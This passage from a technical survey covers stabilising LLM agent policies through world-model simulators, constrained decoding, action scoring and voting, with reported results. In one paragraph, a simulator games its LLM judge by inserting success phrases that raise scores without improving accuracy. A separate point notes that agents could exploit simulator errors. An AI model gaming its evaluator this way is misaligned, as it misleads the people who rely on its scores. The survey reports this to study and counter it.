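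Imperfect randomness can still be good enough for training. Sasso and colleagues trained an agent on GPT-4's unevenly distributed reward locations, and the agent learned to search most of the grid. It then learned to search the rest on the real grid, with far less real experience than an agent that started from scratch.

### Replaying simulated runs in the real environment

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a whole simulated run would also work in the real environment, which accuracy on single steps doesn't show. An agent attempts a task inside the world model, and the researchers then carry out the same actions in the real environment. Their *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start.

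The table shows results, averaged over seven agents, for a world model with 7 billion parameters trained on recorded runs. ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld are text games with fixed rules. WebShop is a simulated online shop with a wide range of products and search results.

| Environment | Next reply exactly right | Success, real environment | Success, world model | Success, replayed | Consistency ratio |
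|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld has the lowest exact accuracy but nearly the highest ratio. Many of its replies marked wrong describe the right state in different words, and these would count as errors under the simulation lemma if each text were a separate state. WebShop's errors are more harmful because the model has to invent search results.

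A high consistency ratio can hide errors that an agent could exploit. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50% of its simulated runs but only 37% of the replays. Its ratio was still 0.99 because it also succeeded 37% of the time in the real environment. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated run but only 69% of the replays. An agent training on those simulated rewards would be rewarded for many runs that fail when replayed. Comparing simulated success with replayed success, which the table also allows, is a better check for such errors.

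Real observations can fix much of the drift in WebShop. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The world model could apparently simulate the shop once it had information about the actual products. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed prompt may leave out facts on which the next observation depends, and rewording the prompt cannot make up for missing facts.

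The world model was also less reliable with weaker agents, whose odd actions were rare in its training data. In SciWorld, a model trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four agents raised the ratio to 0.81. The share of replays that succeeded rose only from 6% to 10%, but the problem matters for training because a policy acts oddly most of the time at the start of reinforcement learning, and a policy that exploits the world model has by definition found actions that the model predicts badly.

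Li and colleagues also used the model to check purchases in WebShop, which are irreversible because they end the run. The agent first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents improved, by 1 to 16 points. More checks did not reliably help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with a limit of two checks, but only to 26% with a limit of 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking fills the agent's history with unfamiliar material. Selection could also contribute, since an agent that keeps proposing purchases until one passes will sometimes find one that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

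### Drift late in long runs

An ordinary language model writes the environment's reply from left to right. A *masked diffusion model* starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it can use a date at the end of a record when it fills in a field at the beginning. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with a 27-billion-parameter left-to-right model as simulators for training agents.

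Programs checked each simulated reply against the state of the environment. For the diffusion model, the share that passed fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25. For the left-to-right model, it fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. Failure rates therefore grew by similar factors, about 2.6 for the diffusion model and 2.7 for the left-to-right model, so the diffusion model's advantage is mostly a lower error rate throughout. Only long runs reach turn 25, and they may involve harder tasks, which could account for part of the decline in both models.

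Deshpande describes this drift as bounded. Two points on a curve can't establish that, and the failure rate might keep rising in longer runs.

The simulator's errors could mislead an agent in several ways. In one run, the simulator let the agent pick up the same thermometer three times. In another, the second page of a list repeated the first, so the agent counted the same songs twice. After returning one error message, the simulator sometimes returned another for every retry.

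Agents trained in the diffusion model's simulation did better in all nine combinations of agent and environment, by about 5 points on average. This may be because their training runs varied more. GRPO compares eight runs of the same task, and the agent learns nothing from them if they all earn the same reward. All eight rewards were the same in 47% of groups with the left-to-right model and 35% with the diffusion model.

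However, varied replies from a simulator are not necessarily realistic. In a game with fixed rules, two different replies to the same action in the same state can't both be right. The diversity score doesn't distinguish differences caused by the agents' actions from those caused by simulator mistakes. Deshpande computed the ScienceWorld rewards by replaying the actions in the real game, which is a better safeguard. The simulator's predicted outcome contradicted the real reward in 5.6% of runs with the diffusion model and 9.4% with the other model, but an agent could not directly gain reward from these contradictions.

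Ordinary code also did much of the simulation in AppWorld, one of the three environments. It checked the agent's calls, searched the records and selected the right page, so the world model did little except format the answer. Success in AppWorld is stronger evidence for the combined system than for the language model.

### Training a simulator on purpose

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained two world models for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and Android phones. It first continued their training on recorded interactions and specialist texts, then taught them to reason before each prediction, and finally applied reinforcement learning with scores from another language model.

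The simulator learned to exploit its judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised the score without making the predictions more accurate. The Qwen Team countered this by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks and by restricting what the judge could see and give credit for. An agent trained in such a simulator may inherit errors that the simulator picked up by exploiting its judge.

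On the team's own benchmark, which compares predictions with real outputs, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8. As in WebShop, search results depend on facts the simulator may not have.

Agents gained little from training in the simulator without further guidance. The team then gave the simulator instructions that described the environment's hidden state and told it to introduce difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results.

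| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None in the simulator | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without added instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with added instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Both benchmarks use real tools, so the gains are not artefacts of the simulation. But the instructions changed both the information and the difficulties, and the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

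In another experiment, the simulator generated fictional worlds and returned search results that deliberately withheld the full answer. Agents trained there scored 50.3% on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine. The number of pages they opened per run rose from 2.5 to about 4.0, while it fell to 1.5 for agents trained on the live engine. A simulator can therefore train agents better than the real environment when it is harder in a useful way. This is an exception to the rule that a simulator should vary as the environment does, and it depends on testing the finished agent in the real environment.

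### Wording and repetition

Few studies directly test how world models respond to paraphrase. Deshpande changed the order of the blocks in the simulator's prompt, such as the rules, the tools and the current state, and reports that this did not affect the diffusion models. These models did better with a map written as plain text than with similar information in a large JSON object, and were more sensitive to odd formatting than left-to-right models were. Deshpande gives no figures for these effects.

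*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that a model's bias in coin flips varies significantly with how the prompt phrases the distribution. Rewording the description of a simulated fridge without changing its meaning might therefore change how often the fridge contains milk. The Qwen Team prepared 12 prompt templates, from about 30 lines to about 1,100, and used ten of them in the second stage of training so that the simulator would handle different formats. This is a sensible precaution, but the benchmark scores don't isolate its effect.

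Most repeated-sampling tests have used dice, coins and grid locations rather than a simulated environment's replies mid-run. A direct test would save the state of a real environment, sample the next observation from that state 100 times, and sample the world model's prediction 100 times under each of several equivalent prompts. Differences in the predictions across prompts would measure sensitivity to wording. The distance between the simulated and real frequencies would measure the transition error in the simulation lemma, including errors from too little or too much variation.

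## Trials of restricting what the model may output

Some remedies for an unstable policy limit what the model can output without changing the model. The mildest is to check each output and prompt the model again if the text is unusable. The strictest is to have the model write a program once, which then chooses every action.

### Parsing and retrying

The choice of parser can greatly change a model's measured score. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt used three parsers to score the same recorded answers from Llama-3-8B to a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. The score was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with a second language model as the parser, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E".

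When the software can't parse the model's output, it can ask the model again. Castillo (2024) allowed three retries when testing GPT-4o-mini in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. If 60% of attempts are valid, the first attempt and all three retries fail only 2.6% of the time.

Repeating a request until the output is valid is a form of *rejection sampling*. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that this method samples exactly from the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs. If the model favours the mug over the bottle by two to one among valid answers, retrying keeps that ratio. Retrying is slow when valid answers are rare, and a greedy policy will usually repeat its mistake. Adding the error message to the prompt can help, but the model is then responding to a different prompt.

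Retrying removes most invalid outputs. It leaves sampling noise among the valid ones, numerical nondeterminism and sensitivity to wording.

### Masks and grammars

*Constrained decoding* prevents invalid text instead of discarding it, so one attempt is enough. The designer supplies a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines the permitted texts. Before each token, the software finds which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

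The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach it. Suppose that a kitchen accepts only "pick lock" and "take mug". The model starts with "pick" with probability 0.6, but continues with "lock" only 1% of the time and otherwise with "up the mug". It starts with "take" with probability 0.4 and always continues with "mug". Both first words can lead to a valid command, so the mask allows both. The agent therefore starts with "pick" 60% of the time, and the mask then forces it to continue with "lock". Among the valid texts that the model would write by itself, the share of "pick lock" is

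$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{0.006}{0.406} \approx 1.5\%$$

An agent that nearly always tried to take the mug now picks the lock in most runs.

Park and colleagues show the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. About half of all the strings started with 0 and could only become 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows that if a model has no preference among the 17 permitted strings, masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of the correct 1/17.

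Their remedy, *grammar-aligned decoding*, aims for the probabilities that rejection sampling would give. It multiplies the probability of each candidate token by c, the chance that the model would complete the text validly from there:

$$Q(w \mid \text{prefix}) \propto P(w \mid \text{prefix}) \times c(\text{prefix}, w)$$

In the kitchen example, c is 0.01 after "pick" and 1 after "take", which gives the correct 1.5%. Computing c exactly is intractable in general, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts by setting c to 1 wherever a valid ending exists, as an ordinary mask does. After each sample, it lowers c according to how much probability the mask removed during sampling. After sampling "pick lock", for example, it would lower c after "pick" to the correct 0.01 for the next sample, because the mask had removed 99% of the probability at that step.

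ASAp suits tasks that need many samples from one prompt. An agent's prompt changes at every step, so the algorithm would have to learn c again each time, and its first sample is no better than one drawn with an ordinary mask. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples by repeated revision and also takes extra computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra computation to training, using reinforcement learning to fit the model to its grammar. This raised the scores of constrained greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. Production systems may well use none of these corrections. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a broad class of fast grammar-constrained decoders samples from the uncorrected distribution.

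### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Masks often enforce JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that format restrictions lowered scores on reasoning tasks, though they often helped with classification. Part of the drop came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer.

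Kurt, whose employer .txt develops software for structured output, objected that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With better-matched prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better on all three reasoning tasks when its output was constrained, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letter puzzle.

Castillo reproduced this result for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task of tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free text and 90% with an enforced JSON format. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in free text and 66% with enforced JSON. It scored only 70% with the same examples when it produced JSON through function calling, which did not enforce the format, so most of the loss came from the format and the prompt rather than from enforcing the format.

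*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, on a larger scale. In one set of its results, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. According to the summary in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), closed-weight models mostly avoided this loss of accuracy.

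*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mask can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. If the model gives the correct answer probability P without the mask, the mask changes it to P/Z. Z is the product, over the tokens of the correct answer, of the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. Since Z is at most 1, P/Z is at least P.

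The proof is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues describe. The kitchen's mask removes nothing while the model generates "take mug", so Z is 1 and the command keeps its probability of 0.4. Without the mask, nearly all of the remaining 0.6 goes to "pick up the mug", which is invalid in the kitchen. With the mask, all of it goes to "pick lock". Both would be wrong answers in an exam, but when an agent acts, a rejected command usually wastes one step, whereas a valid command that the model would hardly ever have chosen may do lasting damage.

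The proof also doesn't cover masks applied while the model reasons, which can help or hurt. A common precaution is to apply the mask only to the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then switches to the required format.

### Masks on tool calls

An agent that calls tools also has to recognise when no tool fits. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests in English and Korean, each with two lists of ten tools, only one of which contained a suitable tool. When the models could output only a tool's name or "None", they picked the right tool more often than when they answered freely. But they correctly declined less often in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and not reliably more often in the other two.

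The constraint restricts the answer to the list and stops the model after one line, and Lee measured these effects separately. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score on declining by 20 points and the list raised it by 19.5, so comparing the constraint only with free generation would have shown almost no effect. Across all the models, the list turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, and 545 of those answers had previously been unreadable. Lee therefore concludes that the list corrects the model's output rather than its judgment.

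The amount of probability the mask removes may serve as a warning. In Lee's data, the amount removed didn't predict the harm to an item below about 0.48, but predicted it strongly above that.

Some masks block the correct action. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) examines an agent that stopped using its tools when its operators required the final answer in JSON. The software applied the JSON grammar from the first token, which blocked the tags that open a tool call, so the agent produced correctly formatted answers without looking anything up. Applying the grammar only after the agent had finished its tool calls fixed the problem.

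A model can still make many errors when a correct mask limits its output. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), restricting the function name to valid candidates eliminated invented functions. When the models did not reason first, however, a 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the wrong function 24.5% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter model 9.5%. After brief reasoning, the larger model failed on 36.5% of tasks, always because of the arguments it gave the function.

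Masks help most when sampling would often produce invalid tokens. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the function-calling accuracy of Dream, a diffusion model, from 63.9% to 22.3%. Constraints brought accuracy at temperature 1 back almost to the greedy level. Much of the harm from sampling here came from invalid output, which a mask can prevent. Even with a mask, sampling can still choose randomly between valid actions.

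### Scoring a fixed list of actions

If there are only a few possible commands, the software can score each one in full and normalise once at the end, which is intractable for a general grammar. In the kitchen example, "pick lock" scores 0.006 and "take mug" scores 0.4, so after normalising "pick lock" has the correct probability of 1.5%.

Carta and colleagues' method, GLAM, uses the scoring formula from SayCan, a 2022 robot planner. In BabyAI-Text, a Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters reached 80% success after 250,000 training steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same architecture with only its word vectors pretrained was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Adding useless actions such as "sleep" and "think" to its list of possible actions didn't slow the pretrained model's learning.

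GLAM's commands were all of similar length, which hid the bias against longer commands. Suppose one action is a single token with probability 0.3 and another consists of three tokens with probability 0.6 each. The longer action's product is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the policy picks the shorter one 58% of the time, even though the model gives each token of the longer one a higher probability. *Length normalisation* takes the Nth root of the product for an action with N tokens. The scores become 0.3 and 0.6, so the policy picks the longer action 67% of the time.

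TWOSOME, the method of Tan and colleagues, normalises an action's probability by its number of words instead of tokens. Their model's tokenizer splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first part has a probability of at most about 0.2, but once it appears, the second is almost certain. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, for example, their product is 0.095. Token normalisation raises this to 0.31 only because the tokenizer splits the word, while word normalisation leaves it at 0.095.

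The choice of normalisation affected the stability of training. Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two cooking tasks and two household tasks, with three random seeds each. Without normalisation, the model learned quickly at first, but its performance then collapsed in three of the four tasks. Token normalisation reduced the instability but slowed learning on the cooking tasks. With word normalisation, the model learned the best policy in all four tasks.

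Normalising for length also makes the policy more random. When all the actions have the same number of tokens N, taking the Nth root of their probabilities is the same as setting the temperature to N. If "pick lock" and "take mug" have two tokens each, the probability of "pick lock" rises from 1.5% to 11%. A designer who normalises for length may therefore need to lower the temperature.

Scoring removes invalid actions, parsing errors and the distortion caused by masks. Always taking the top-scoring action removes sampling noise too. The scores still depend on rounding, the wording of the prompt and the names of the actions.

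### Adding learned values

A language model's probabilities reflect which action sounds plausible, not which one earns the most reward. Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, combine the two. At each step, a fixed 7-billion-parameter model suggests an action five times in free text, and a simple rule maps each suggestion to a permitted action. A small network, trained on rewards, estimates the action value Q of each candidate. The agent then samples from the candidates, favouring those with high values. With very many suggestions, the policy would approach

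$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto p(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where p is the language model's probability and a smaller α gives the learned values more weight.

Accurate action values make the policy less sensitive to wording. In the earlier example, rewording the prompt lowered the mug's probability from 0.55 to 0.43, and the mug and the bottle had action values of 0.8 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, the learned action values multiply the mug's odds by e², or about 7.4. The mug's probability is then 0.90 before the rewording and 0.85 after it, so the shift shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5.

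The agent can't choose an action that the language model never generates, however high its value. If rewording the prompt lowers an action's probability from 0.3 to 0.05, the chance that it appears among five candidates falls from 83% to 23%. Because the candidates are sampled at random, runs differ even if the agent always takes the one with the highest value. The value network also takes text as input, so a new template could change its estimates.

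Yan and colleagues' main result is that their method learns faster than conventional reinforcement learning, needing over 90% fewer samples when learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. They tested it on a cooking game, a small grid game and household tasks with up to 50 permitted actions.

### Writing the policy once, as code

The language model doesn't have to take part in every decision. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) proposes *PromptPO*, a method in which Gemini 3 Pro reads Python descriptions of the states, actions and rewards, then writes policies as Python programs. Each round produces ten programs. The software runs them in the environment and returns the best one's results to the model, which comments on the results and writes new versions. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and rewrites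 the code.

PromptPO matched or beat the best conventional algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much experience. The 15 appear to include two grid worlds that neither approach solved. PromptPO did worse on simulated robots that require precise control of joint forces. Many of the programs the model wrote were simple controllers or sets of rules, but in the grid worlds it wrote planning algorithms that recalculated the route at every step.

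A finished program takes the same action whenever it receives the same history of observations, unless it draws random numbers itself, because it doesn't depend on a prompt, token sampling or server load. The variation occurs instead at the writing stage, where two attempts may produce quite different programs. This is easier to manage because an engineer can test one program thousands of times and keep it. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill average over three seeds, which is too few to show how much the results vary between attempts.

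Code needs observations it can read reliably, so a program suits a grid or a blood-sugar reading far better than a customer's email. If the program extracts the goal from a line beginning "Goal:", a new template may break it completely, whereas a language model would only become less accurate.

### Is a valid action a stable one?

Nguyen and colleagues report how results on the last-letter puzzle vary over random seeds and prompt wordings. The table below gives average accuracy in per cent and standard deviation. In the first two columns, the model reasons freely and a second model extracts the answer from the same reasoning, without a mask in the first column and with one in the second. In the last column, a mask forces both the reasoning and the answer into JSON.

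| Model | Free extraction | Masked extraction | All in masked JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.7 ± 4.3 | 66.1 ± 4.8 | 45.4 ± 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 ± 7.5 | 60.4 ± 7.1 | 41.9 ± 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 ± 11.4 | 72.4 ± 10.6 | 78.4 ± 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9 ± 5.6 | 68.7 ± 5.2 | 69.1 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.1 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 2.6 | 71.6 ± 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8 ± 1.2 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 77 ± 27 |

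Masking the extracted answer raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points but hardly changed the spread. The JSON column uses different prompts, so its larger spreads don't measure the effect of the mask, though they show that a model restricted to valid output can still vary by more than 25 points. In Tam and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini over nine prompts, enforcing a JSON format reduced the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.7 points on mathematics problems but raised it from 5.7 to 6.9 on shuffled objects.

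The clearest evidence that restricting output to valid actions does not make a policy stable comes from agents. The policies that Aissi and colleagues trained scored only permitted actions, with length normalisation, but still lost up to about 30 points when the template changed. Carta and colleagues' agent was even more fragile when they replaced its commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". Its success fell by 87%, to 0.12, although every choice was still valid.

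Even if restricting the output doesn't make the action probabilities steadier, it can still limit the damage from an unstable policy by excluding the most harmful actions. For example, if an airline's software lets the agent choose "issue refund" only after the database confirms that the customer is eligible, rewording the request can't make the agent refund an ineligible customer.

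## Trials of voting, averaging and abstaining

Restricting an agent to valid actions doesn't make its choice among them more stable. Other remedies query the model several times and combine the results.

| Design | What the software does | Variation it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on each action | Samples several proposals for the next action and carries out the most common one | Sampling and numerical noise at each step |
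| Voting on final answers | Completes several runs and returns the most common answer | Run-to-run variation in the answer |
| Averaging over prompt formulations | Computes the action probabilities with several templates and acts on their average | Wording sensitivity |
| Abstaining on disagreement | Completes several runs and answers only if they agree | Variation in the answers it gives, because it withholds the rest |

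None of these designs removes an error that all the runs share. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, combining runs reduces variance but not bias. Suppose an airline's agent wrongly approves 10% of refunds on average, and the software pays only if three independent runs all approve. If every case carries the same 10% risk, all three runs make the mistake in 0.1% of cases. If the model instead gets the same one case in ten wrong every time, all three runs make the mistake in 10% of cases, and the check prevents no errors.

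### Self-consistency

Most voting methods for language models go back to *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many lines of reasoning for each question at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on a test of grade-school mathematics, up from 56.5% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may not lead to the model's most probable answer, while voting counts all the sampled lines that reach the same answer.

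*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote shares as an estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. With more samples, the winner converges on the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are scattered. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. With two possible answers and a 40% chance of the right one, a vote of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

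*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) states that the error of a vote falls exponentially with the number of voters if each voter does better than chance and their mistakes are independent given the true answer.

Voting doesn't make a model less sensitive to a bad prompt either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their worked examples with random ones, the greedy accuracy of another Google model, LaMDA-137B, fell by 2.2 points, from 17.1% to 14.9%. With voting over 40 samples, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 27.7% to 23.4%. They count this as robustness because voting with the corrupted examples still beat greedy decoding with the correct ones.

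### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to single actions. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary placement and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

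MAKER made every move correctly. It handles each move with separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software samples responses until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call. It discards badly formatted responses and those that exceed 750 tokens, because these are wrong more often.

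To see why so few votes are enough, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one candidate leads by k votes. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right move has some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong move wins, with probability p^w (1 − p)^(w+k). Each sequence that the right move wins is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, and the total probabilities of the two outcomes have the same ratio. One candidate eventually wins, so these totals add up to 1, which gives

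$$P(\text{step right}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The probability of solving the whole puzzle is this figure raised to the power 1,048,575. For p = 0.99, the results are:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Average votes per step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
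| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Increasing the number of votes by a third raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. In general, the required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER's lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of success if the model's error rate is below about 0.36% per step. The measured rate for responses of normal length was around 0.1%.

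The formula also shows that requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds of the likelier action to the power k. With two single-token actions, this has the same effect as dividing the temperature by k. In the near-tie between the mug and the bottle, requiring a lead of ten votes at temperature 1 gives the same probabilities as one draw at temperature 0.1. The rewording then cuts the mug's probability from 0.88 to 0.05, so this kind of voting, like greedy decoding, is sensitive to wording when actions are nearly tied.

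### The conditions behind that result

MAKER did no planning, because its prompt included a procedure that determined every move. The model moved the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disk. Otherwise, it made the only legal move with another disk. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had models vote on how to break a problem into parts. That system multiplied five-digit numbers without error, but those problems also had a single right answer.

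The steps were also short and separate. Each call received only the current position, so the model never saw the kind of long history of mistakes that misled the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Voting on long stretches of work would fail because correct responses would almost never accumulate votes. With 99% accuracy per move, only about one response in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right.

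Each position had only one right move, which the software could recognise by exact comparison. An agent writing an email has many good options, and two good emails would rarely count as votes for the same action.

Finally, the errors had to be nearly independent. In a test on 10,000 random steps, two runs never made a mistake at the same step. In the full run, however, the first two votes at a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. One step needed 18 votes because the model often misread which disk was on top of a peg.

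Voting can lower accuracy at a step even when average accuracy is high. Suppose p is 0.99 at every step except one, where it is 0.4. With k = 4, the right move wins the vote at that step only 16% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 16% of the time. Raising k to 10 would lower that limit to about 2%. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt to make errors less correlated, but they did not test this.

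### Voting on actions on the web

In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested voting with an agent that clicks, types and scrolls on web pages. At each step, the model proposed several actions, a second model grouped equivalent proposals, and the software carried out the action with the most votes. They tested the agent on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks that programs can check, and on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks on real websites and uses a language model to judge the results.

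| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

The gain on WebArena-Lite may be due to chance. Each task was run three times, for 495 runs in total. If the runs were independent, the 4.4-point gain with ten proposals would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The drop on Online-Mind2Web is more convincing, at about 2.4 standard errors, although each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark.

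Lee and colleagues suggest that votes on Online-Mind2Web were split because the software treated equivalent actions as different. This can't easily explain the whole fall, because the second model had already grouped equivalent proposals. On another benchmark, grouping raised success by only 1.2 points with eight proposals and 0.3 with 16. Voting may also make an agent too predictable. A stuck agent may need an unlikely action to get out, and a vote nearly always rejects it. DeepSWE's losses under greedy decoding may have had a similar cause.

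On the longer tasks, having the same model judge the candidate actions and choose one worked better than a vote. Success rose from 20.2% to 27.4% on Online-Mind2Web but hardly changed on WebArena-Lite. The judge sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. The success rate was 35.0% on tasks where this happened and 46.9% on the others. Longer and harder tasks give the judge more chances to overrule the vote, so the overruling did not necessarily cause the failures.

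Lee and colleagues therefore called the judge only when the vote was close. Success rose to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and the method used slightly fewer tokens than judging every step. These are the best results from several thresholds tried on the same tasks. Success on WebArena-Lite averaged 45.6% across all the thresholds.

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions for a command-line task and a different model judge which to carry out. Success rates rose by 5 to 10%, and repeated attempts at the same task became more consistent. By the performance-difference lemma, the combined policy is at least as good as the proposing model alone if the chosen actions have a non-negative average advantage in the situations the combined policy visits.

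A judge can correct a mistake that most of the proposals share, as long as one proposal is right. But the judges in this experiment were much better agents than the proposing models. They solved 82% and 88% of the tasks by themselves, while the proposing models solved 47% and 73%. The gain therefore doesn't show that repeated sampling helps without a stronger model, and an operator who can afford the stronger model could use it as the agent.

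### Voting on final answers

Mehta compared voting with abstaining in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. The full study used 200 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two documents mixed with eight irrelevant ones. Four models could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

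| Model | One run | Vote of three | Vote of ten | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

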